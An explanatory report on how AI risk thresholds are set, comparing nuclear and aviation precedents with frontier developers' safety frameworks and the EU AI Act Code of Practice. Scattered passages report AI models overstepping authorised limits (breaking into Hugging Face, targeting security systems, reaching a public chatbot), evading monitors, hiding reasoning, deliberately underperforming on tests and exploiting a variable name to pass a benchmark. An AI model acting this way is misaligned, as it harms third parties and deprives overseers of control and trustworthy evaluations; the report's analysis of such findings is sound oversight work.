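American nuclear regulators slowly went through the same steps in public. In 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety but did not define the phrase. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited the job, issued its numerical safety goals in 1986. By then, the two agencies had been licensing power reactors for almost thirty years.

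In the meantime, regulators relied on cautious engineering. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes how they imagined severe accidents and used pessimistic assumptions to put an upper bound on the consequences for the public. They also required several layers of protection, so that one failure would not be enough to cause a disaster. They approved a plant if they had reasonable assurance that it posed "no undue risk", but they did not say how much risk remained, and they had no method for calculating it until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

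Several experts proposed numerical safety thresholds before the NRC adopted any. In 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation, and defined "serious" by the radiation dose people would receive. Three years later, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the same frequency but defined a serious accident as one comparable to the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner. The same frequency now meant a different tolerance for risk because the committee had defined the harm differently.

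The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 gave the work new urgency. A presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better, and in 1980 the advisory committee published trial goals that made the value judgements unusually plain:

- The committee used coal as its yardstick. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, which is more than a year's output from a one-gigawatt plant. It proposed an upper limit of ten delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two.
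- It set limits on early deaths that were five times stricter than those on later deaths from cancer.
- It suggested that plants should spend up to $1 million to prevent a delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to prevent an early death.

Hossein Nourbakhsh, who wrote the NRC's history, calls setting such criteria a "predominantly social and political task". Engineers could estimate the deaths from coal, but they could not show that coal was the right comparison.

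The NRC published proposed goals for comment in February 1982, began a two-year evaluation in March 1983 and issued the final policy in August 1986. Under the policy, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that an average person living within a mile already faces. At American accident rates of the time, that limit was about one in two million per year. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths within ten miles.

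The background death rates are measured, but the NRC chose the 0.1% and the distances. The 1983 version of the cancer goal covered people within 50 miles, a distance the NRC later shortened. People who live further away face less danger, so averaging over a wider area makes the same reactor look safer. The shorter distance gave more weight to the people most exposed.

According to a later NRC letter, the agency had declared in 1985, before it set these goals, that existing plants posed no undue risk. The goals did not become binding limits. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, explains that the policy was not a regulation but influenced how the agency analysed new requirements, including safety improvements to existing plants.

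The history of nuclear regulation can support either side of the argument about AI. Regulators controlled nuclear power for decades without stating how much risk was tolerable, so safety rules can exist without a numerical threshold. But nobody could operate a power reactor without a licence, and the regulator decided whether the evidence was good enough.

### Why aviation could set a number

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours came from accident records. According to European guidance on the rule, airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which meant at most one accident caused by system failure per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically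 and divided the allowance equally between them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

The first two figures are measurements. Requiring new aircraft only to match the old record is a value judgement, and the guidance itself describes the figure of a hundred as arbitrary.

Nobody can check such a low failure rate just by watching aircraft fly, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how those failures could combine. The method works because an aircraft has a fixed design, known parts and a limited range of uses.

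Nuclear regulators had far fewer accidents to learn from, but reactor designs were bounded too. A reactor holds a known amount of radioactive material, stays in one place and has a containment building around it. Analysts could trace what would happen if a pump and its backup both failed, and estimate how much radiation would reach people nearby.

A frontier model has neither a long accident record nor a bounded design, and nobody fully understands why it fails. Many of the worst scenarios also involve attackers, who will look for weaknesses in the safeguards and share what they find. Failure rates from past tests are therefore a less reliable guide for AI than for a mechanical part such as a pump. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which would give AI risk analysts more evidence before a disaster happens.

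### Who should set the number?

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, since a company bears only part of the harm its model might cause. They would still have companies start experimenting with their own risk thresholds, because companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model. A regulator could also set the risk tolerance and let companies work out the capability thresholds. It would then need enough expertise to check the companies' estimates, and perhaps to make its own.

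Raman and colleagues similarly argue that regulators should decide how severe a harm society will accept, and developers should keep their models below that level. They also want developers, rather than the businesses that build products on their models, to estimate the risk of single catastrophic events. Their Berkeley proposal covers much more than mass-casualty attacks, including discrimination, misinformation and unwelcome changes to social norms. Including these harms avoids counting only what is easy to count, but makes it much harder to find a single number that covers them all. The researchers therefore also rely on qualitative judgements and on deliberation among many groups.

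For each unsolved problem, Ziosi and colleagues list who is best placed to work on it. They don't propose a number for the threshold or a single body to set it. For defining acceptance criteria that relate to actual harm, they name developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public. They leave regulators off that list but include them on the list for getting developers to apply their criteria consistently. This gives government a smaller part than the other two proposals do, although Ziosi and colleagues don't argue that regulators should stay out of the decision.

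The worked example suggests a way to divide the task. The developer is best placed to measure how much its model helps an attacker, while governments have intelligence that companies lack about how many people might attempt an attack. But no special knowledge entitles either of them to choose the tolerance of ten deaths. The case for a public body is strongest for that choice, because a public body can be held accountable to the people who bear the risk.

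### Can such uncertain estimates bind anyone?

The main objection to risk thresholds, which some participants raised at the Paris meeting, is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well enough. If experts can't say whether to expect five attempts a year or 500, a tolerance of ten deaths might require either no safeguards or safeguards that stop 99% of the added harm. A developer could fairly complain about a law that halted its product based on such uncertain estimates.

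Defenders of risk thresholds reply that a capability threshold depends on the same estimate but leaves it unstated. Raman and colleagues write that capability evaluations "encode risk tolerances in more implicit ways". Suppose a company requires safeguards only when a model triples an attacker's chance of success. Even if nobody at the company has done the calculation, it is accepting up to 100 added deaths a year without any safeguards if there are 50 attempts a year, and up to 1,000 if there are 500.

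Nobody can avoid uncertainty about risk, but that doesn't mean a risk estimate should have the force of law. Honest experts might differ a hundredfold on the number of attackers, whereas testers can usually agree on whether a model completed a task. A developer that wanted to release its model could pick the lower figure, and the choice would be harder to spot because the result would look precise. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no single person controls the result.

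They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve. Companies would rely mainly on capability thresholds but use risk thresholds to help set them. If the estimated risk exceeded the tolerated level, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or carry out more tests. The regulator might also be able to veto a release. Stating the tolerance in advance would make it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

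The NRC's advisers took much the same view of reactors in 1979. They accepted that risk estimates were uncertain and that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision. But they thought numerical goals could serve as yardsticks for that judgement.

Uncertainty also matters less when every plausible estimate leads to the same decision. If experts expect between 20 and 500 attempts a year, a tolerance of ten deaths requires safeguards that stop between 75% and 99% of the added harm, depending on the estimate. A developer whose safeguards stop half of it fails on every estimate, and one whose safeguards stop 99.5% passes on all of them. For developers in between, the result depends on which expert is right, so the rule has to specify whether they pass when the estimates disagree.

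## How do developers set and revise their own thresholds?

Frontier AI developers write their own capability thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what ambiguous results mean. They publish the rules in safety frameworks, as sixteen companies promised at Seoul. The table compares one threshold each from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

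| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Critical, for cybersecurity | CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons | Cyber uplift level 1 |
| Wording, in brief | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | The model helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
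| Evidence | Automated tests, expert testing and "holistic judgment" | Automated tests, expert testing and trials of how much the model helps people | Early-warning tests with an alert level set below the threshold itself |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Leadership, which must brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly | Internal governance bodies |
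| What follows | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Filters, monitoring and tighter security | A response plan and stronger safeguards |
| Who outside can object | Testers and experts, if OpenAI invites them | Outside reviewers, whom the Trust can request and must approve | Nobody has a formal right, though Google may alert governments to a serious risk |

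The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, elects some of the company's directors. It comes closest to an independent check of anything in the table, but it has a reviewing role and no veto. OpenAI's employees can report suspected breaches of its framework, again to the company itself. A state law can now make a published framework compulsory, and OpenAI (2026) has written a second document to show how its practices meet such laws, though it still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

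### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper testing before it decides whether the model has crossed the real threshold. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its advice.

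OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology show how much choice goes into those scores. That level covers, among other things, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. As a stand-in, OpenAI uses related scientific problems with unpublished answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results for Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026:

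| What the model had to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

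Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds. To set the last three, OpenAI drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it wrote each time that setting a threshold was "difficult". It expects to change both the methods and the thresholds.

OpenAI had also just retired two older tests. In one, the model had to pick out which proteins in each set of five would bind to a target, and it wasn't told how many would. Some versions of the model inferred that there was only one because a variable name contained "single_true".

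The outcome is probably right, since Astra fell well short on three of the four tests. But there is no published rule for combining the results, so the Safety Advisory Group would have to use its own judgment if a model scored 0.62 on the first test and fell short on the others.

### Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Earlier that year, Anthropic had described CB-2 as the point at which a model gives capable teams significant help in making weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19.

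The two parts of that finding require different evidence. For a known weapon, testers can break the process into steps and run uplift studies on them. There is no known process for a novel weapon, so evaluators have to use related tasks, as OpenAI did, and ask experts what success on them would mean. The finding that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 therefore depends more on judgement than the finding that it had reached CB-1, and it also means the company does not have to adopt stronger safeguards.

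Anthropic both defines its threshold for novel weapons and judges whether its own models reach it. On 26 May 2026, it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The new wording may well be better. In September, Anthropic decided that its own model was below the revised threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work, although the finding did not oblige it to. This is a sensible way to handle a borderline case, because the extra work gets done whether or not the model has crossed the threshold.

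### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about Astra's cyber abilities. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this view the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, but it published no scores.

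The announcement came at a bad time for OpenAI. In July, during a cybersecurity test, agents running another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved.

On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company named Astra as its first model at the Critical level, and it released the model two days later. By then it had published a good deal of evidence, though some of it was weaker than it looked:

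- **Known flaws.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI warned that the model may have seen some of the answers in training. In one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from memory and used that.
- **Recent flaws.** OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws along the way.
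- **A browser.** Working without human guidance, Astra broke out of a widely used browser in 29 hours. Experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release.
- **An operating system.** Within 12 hours, Astra found new flaws in a hardened system and used one to gain higher privileges.

The outside evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, including attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

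Whether this meets the Critical threshold depends on how one reads the words "many" and "hardened". OpenAI's experts showed Astra defeating one browser and one operating system. OpenAI withheld the targets' names and settings to protect systems that might still be vulnerable, so outsiders can't check how well hardened the targets were. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results to keep Astra at High, but it chose the more cautious label.

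### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework did not specify any. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

In August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some Astra training and testing as compliant on 18 August, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. In the same post, OpenAI promised changes to the framework that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. The system card of 3 September still used the old Critical threshold.

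OpenAI can argue that it complied. Until 1 September it had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and by the time it was sure, it had strengthened the safeguards. It also specified that the safeguards had to prevent attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

The timing weakens this defence. OpenAI declared in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough, so there was never a time when the public knew that the model had crossed the threshold and the halt was in force. OpenAI also wrote the standard for those safeguards while it was preparing the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already said that, for misuse at the lower High level, it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

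OpenAI published figures for the safeguards. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving disallowed cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol targeted the surrounding security systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. Four private companies tried to get past the finished safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. But OpenAI did not state what refusal rate would have been too low. The Safety Advisory Group and the leadership based their decision on the full safeguards report, which is internal.

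### The terms of release

OpenAI sold a restricted version of Astra to most customers and limited its advanced cyber abilities to a few. A small group of testers got access first. Vetted defenders were to follow through Daybreak Blue, a programme for security work that lifts some of the restrictions. On tasks that asked for a sample attack to prove a flaw is real, the standard version completed 2.4% and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. In a separate test of advanced cyber work, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests even with Daybreak Blue.

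A second system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that seems to go beyond what the user authorised. It runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it stops the task, and it does not cover one older developer interface.

Monitoring had also become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI pointed out that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. That is reassuring about the model's behaviour, but a capability threshold works only if the test shows what the model can do. A model that can hide its abilities therefore weakens the threshold as well as the monitoring.

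### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Under a later version, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only if it had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. If it couldn't do so in time, it had to reduce the risk by other means or withdraw the model.

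Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer hold back development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead of that commitment, Anthropic now publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" that sets out its safety goals, and reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. It also separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

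In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its main argument for dropping the pause was that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its influence over safety. Anthropic had also found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it doubted that a company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

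This argument has some force, because a pause by one company doesn't remove a danger that its rivals are also creating. But Anthropic knew about competitors when it made the commitment in 2023, and an advance commitment is meant to bind a company even when keeping it becomes difficult.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to impose pauses "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". Any company always has that freedom, but outsiders knew from the earlier policy when Anthropic would have to pause.

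A developer can also make smaller changes to a standard around the time it starts to apply. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that this would avoid rushed work. Critics learned of both changes because Anthropic disclosed them.

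Some revisions tightened the rules, at least in part. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI began to track AI self-improvement as a separate category but stopped tracking persuasion, which it said did not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

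### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also assess that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", publicly admit the change, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". It says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

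Suppose OpenAI normally requires safeguards that stop 99% of the harm a model would add, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that stop 60%. OpenAI could drop to 70% and still be more protective than the rival, even though its model would let through 30% of the harm instead of 1%. OpenAI could argue, perhaps correctly, that the overall risk had hardly changed because attackers would use the rival's model anyway. But its standard would then depend on that of a less careful company.

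When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. A rival's weak safeguards can therefore influence the decision without the public admission that the special clause requires. OpenAI justified Astra's release by the strength of its own safeguards, not by what its competitors were doing.

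Anthropic's older policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 of the policy discusses competitors in a separate appendix. Google DeepMind describes some of its safeguards as recommendations to the industry, because they would do little for society unless other developers adopted them too.

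A commitment to pause only with a significant lead can bind at most one company at a time, because only one can be clearly ahead. Even if every developer adopted the rule, it would bind none of them in a close race.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from each of the others would have reached only 52%. Almost none stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specified what capability would make them pause development.

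The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies more broadly. For the *AI Safety Index* of winter 2025, eight experts reviewed 35 indicators in six areas, one of which was safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

Both ratings came out before Anthropic's rewrite and before Astra. They also measure mostly what companies write and disclose, and a company could behave well despite a vague framework or abandon an excellent one. The low scores do show that most developers had left themselves plenty of discretion.

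### Do self-set thresholds bind?

The rewritten policy and the competitor clauses suggest that developers loosen their thresholds when keeping them becomes burdensome. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence against this.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The monitoring it added uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

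OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave the model as an example of one the company holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

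These were real sacrifices, and they show that a developer will sometimes hold back what it could release. They are less informative about thresholds, because neither pause happened because a model crossed a line in OpenAI's framework that required it to stop everything. An actual break-in and the early evidence on Astra set off the summer pause. The September pause followed further incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

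The shelved release is a stronger example. A successor to a Critical model needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour, so failing the internal tests could have meant failing to meet the framework's requirements. But OpenAI has not published a score that GPT-6.1 Astra had to reach, and it could decide at any time that the model is ready. The year's events are mostly evidence of a company using its discretion cautiously while under intense scrutiny. That caution has not yet been tested by a rival pulling ahead.

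Anthropic showed similar restraint without a written duty to do so. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that relies partly on TechCrunch, reports that the company delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

OpenAI no longer seems to think it is enough for each developer to set its own thresholds. In its post on human control, published on 30 November, it complained of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It called for shared capability thresholds, which developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. It wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

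OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores to start the process, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play.

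## What did the European Union decide, and what did it leave to developers?

The European Union has decided which frontier models its AI Act covers and what steps their developers must take, but each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office by demanding evidence, testing models and imposing fines.

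### Which models the Act covers

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The term covers dangers specific to the most advanced models that could affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Increasing the training text to 17 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵ and cross it.

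The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same category as those above it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary law that does not require renegotiating the AI Act. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

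### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. The article does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

A developer can use the Code of Practice to show that it is meeting these duties. Independent experts wrote the Code for the Commission and published it in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news article, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in summer 2025. A company that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55 and must find another adequate way to show that it meets them.

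The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Act allowed the Commission to impose detailed common rules itself if the Code was not ready by August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. The Commission judged the Code adequate on 1 August 2025 and did not use that power.

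### What a signatory must define, justify and report

The Code's Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The signatory defines its own risk tiers for each. Under Measure 4.1, it must explain and justify how it uses those tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

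| | What the Code fixes | What the signatory chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | They describe capabilities, are measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached | How many tiers there are, and how capable a model must be to reach each one |
| Risk estimates | They cover both probability and severity | Whether to use numbers or words such as "moderate" |
| Safety margin | It allows for flawed tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail | How large it is |
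| Decision | The signatory may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | What counts as acceptable |

The signatory writes all this into a safety framework, along with the safeguards it would need at each tier and when it expects to reach the next one. It must also say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions, but the Code doesn't require it to give them any influence. METR (2025) has published a template for such a framework, with sample wording and blanks for the company to fill in.

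For each model, the signatory also sends the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and a description of the conditions under which that justification would fail. Under Measure 7.7, the report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the Office doesn't approve the model before release. If the Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can send a shorter interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later.

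The Code sets no numerical limit on the harm a company may risk, but it does use figures elsewhere. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. They must also protect against outside attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

If OpenAI uses its High and Critical levels as its tiers for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra has already reached the top tier, Critical. The Code would then require OpenAI to add a tier that Astra has not reached, but OpenAI would be free to choose how far above Critical to place it.

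### Does deciding in advance help?

Supporters of this approach argue that it at least makes companies commit early. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that developers choose their own level of risk, but says that criteria fixed in advance stop them from changing that level when they want to release a model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the same argument for measurable risk tiers.

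The Code makes late changes more visible but does not prevent them. A signatory may revise its framework, including its tiers, if it records what it changed and why, and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. The revised framework must still be at least "state of the art", but that phrase does not specify a level of risk.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. If the Code had existed then and had treated the change as an ordinary update, Anthropic could have waited until the day before the release to tell the AI Office.

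Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code also lets companies decide what counts as an adequate justification, and that many value judgements look like technical details. In certain tests of Astra's abilities, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. This is a cautious choice because it risks overstating what the model can do. Another company with an equally capable model could count refusals as failures, report a lower score and stay below its own tier. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy to expose such choices.

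### How the drafts changed

An earlier version of the Code would have given the AI Office more influence over the tiers. Under the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories would still have set the tiers, but they would have had to follow any guidance from the Office, "including but not limited to the choice of unacceptable level of risk". All signatories would also have used a fixed and comparable scale where possible.

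This would have given the Office a direct way to introduce a public threshold, though only after it had written the guidance. If the Office had advised that a model must not enable a beginner to make a known biological weapon, signatories would have had to reflect that advice in their tiers.

By March 2025, the decision rested more clearly with the developer. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) had signatories compare a model's risks with their own criteria and use the result to "inform" the decision whether to proceed. A company could have found a risk unacceptable, considered that finding and still released the model.

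The final version closed that gap by allowing a signatory to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. But the final measure on tiers omits the second draft's rule on guidance and its common scale. The Code therefore became stricter about following the criteria but gave the public body less say in setting them.

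The AI Office keeps some of its earlier influence through the chapter's introduction, which says that signatories must interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The Office could try to use that sentence to narrow the choice of tiers. A company could object that general guidance on the Act cannot replace criteria that the Code explicitly asks the company to define.

The third draft required security of at least "SL3", a level defined by the research organisation RAND. The final version also lets each signatory set its own security goal, but that goal must cover the attackers described above.

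### What can the AI Office do about a lax criterion?

Suppose a developer sets its tier for cyberattacks so high that a model can break into hospital networks without reaching it. The AI Office can't simply replace the tier with a lower one, but it has several other options:

1. **Demand information.** Under Article 91, it can ask for the test results and reasoning behind the tier.
2. **Test the model.** Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
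3. **Negotiate.** The Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.
4. **Require measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can require safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
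5. **Impose a fine.** WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The power to test is a real change. In May 2026, before that power applied, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company about it. Since August, developers have risked a fine if they refuse access for a formal evaluation.

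These powers work best when an evaluation shows that the model is dangerous. If it shows that the model can attack hospitals, for example, the Commission can require safeguards regardless of the developer's tier. If the evaluation is inconclusive, the Commission has to argue that the tier is not "appropriate" under the Code, or that the developer has not properly assessed and mitigated the risk under Article 55. The developer can reply that the law set no limit on acceptable risk.

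The Commission could still shape the threshold through individual cases. If it fined a company for accepting a certain risk and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine, other developers would know that they could be fined for accepting the same risk. That would produce a public threshold of sorts, but only after a company had released a model and the Commission had investigated it.

### The first information requests

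The AI Office began using its powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

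Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered the safety and security of models, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other covered transparency and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. That number therefore doesn't show how many frontier developers had to defend their safety decisions.

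It is also unclear whether the companies had to answer the requests. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". A company doesn't have to answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, did not distinguish simple requests from other requests when the EU adopted it, and the Act allows fines for ignoring a request made under that article.

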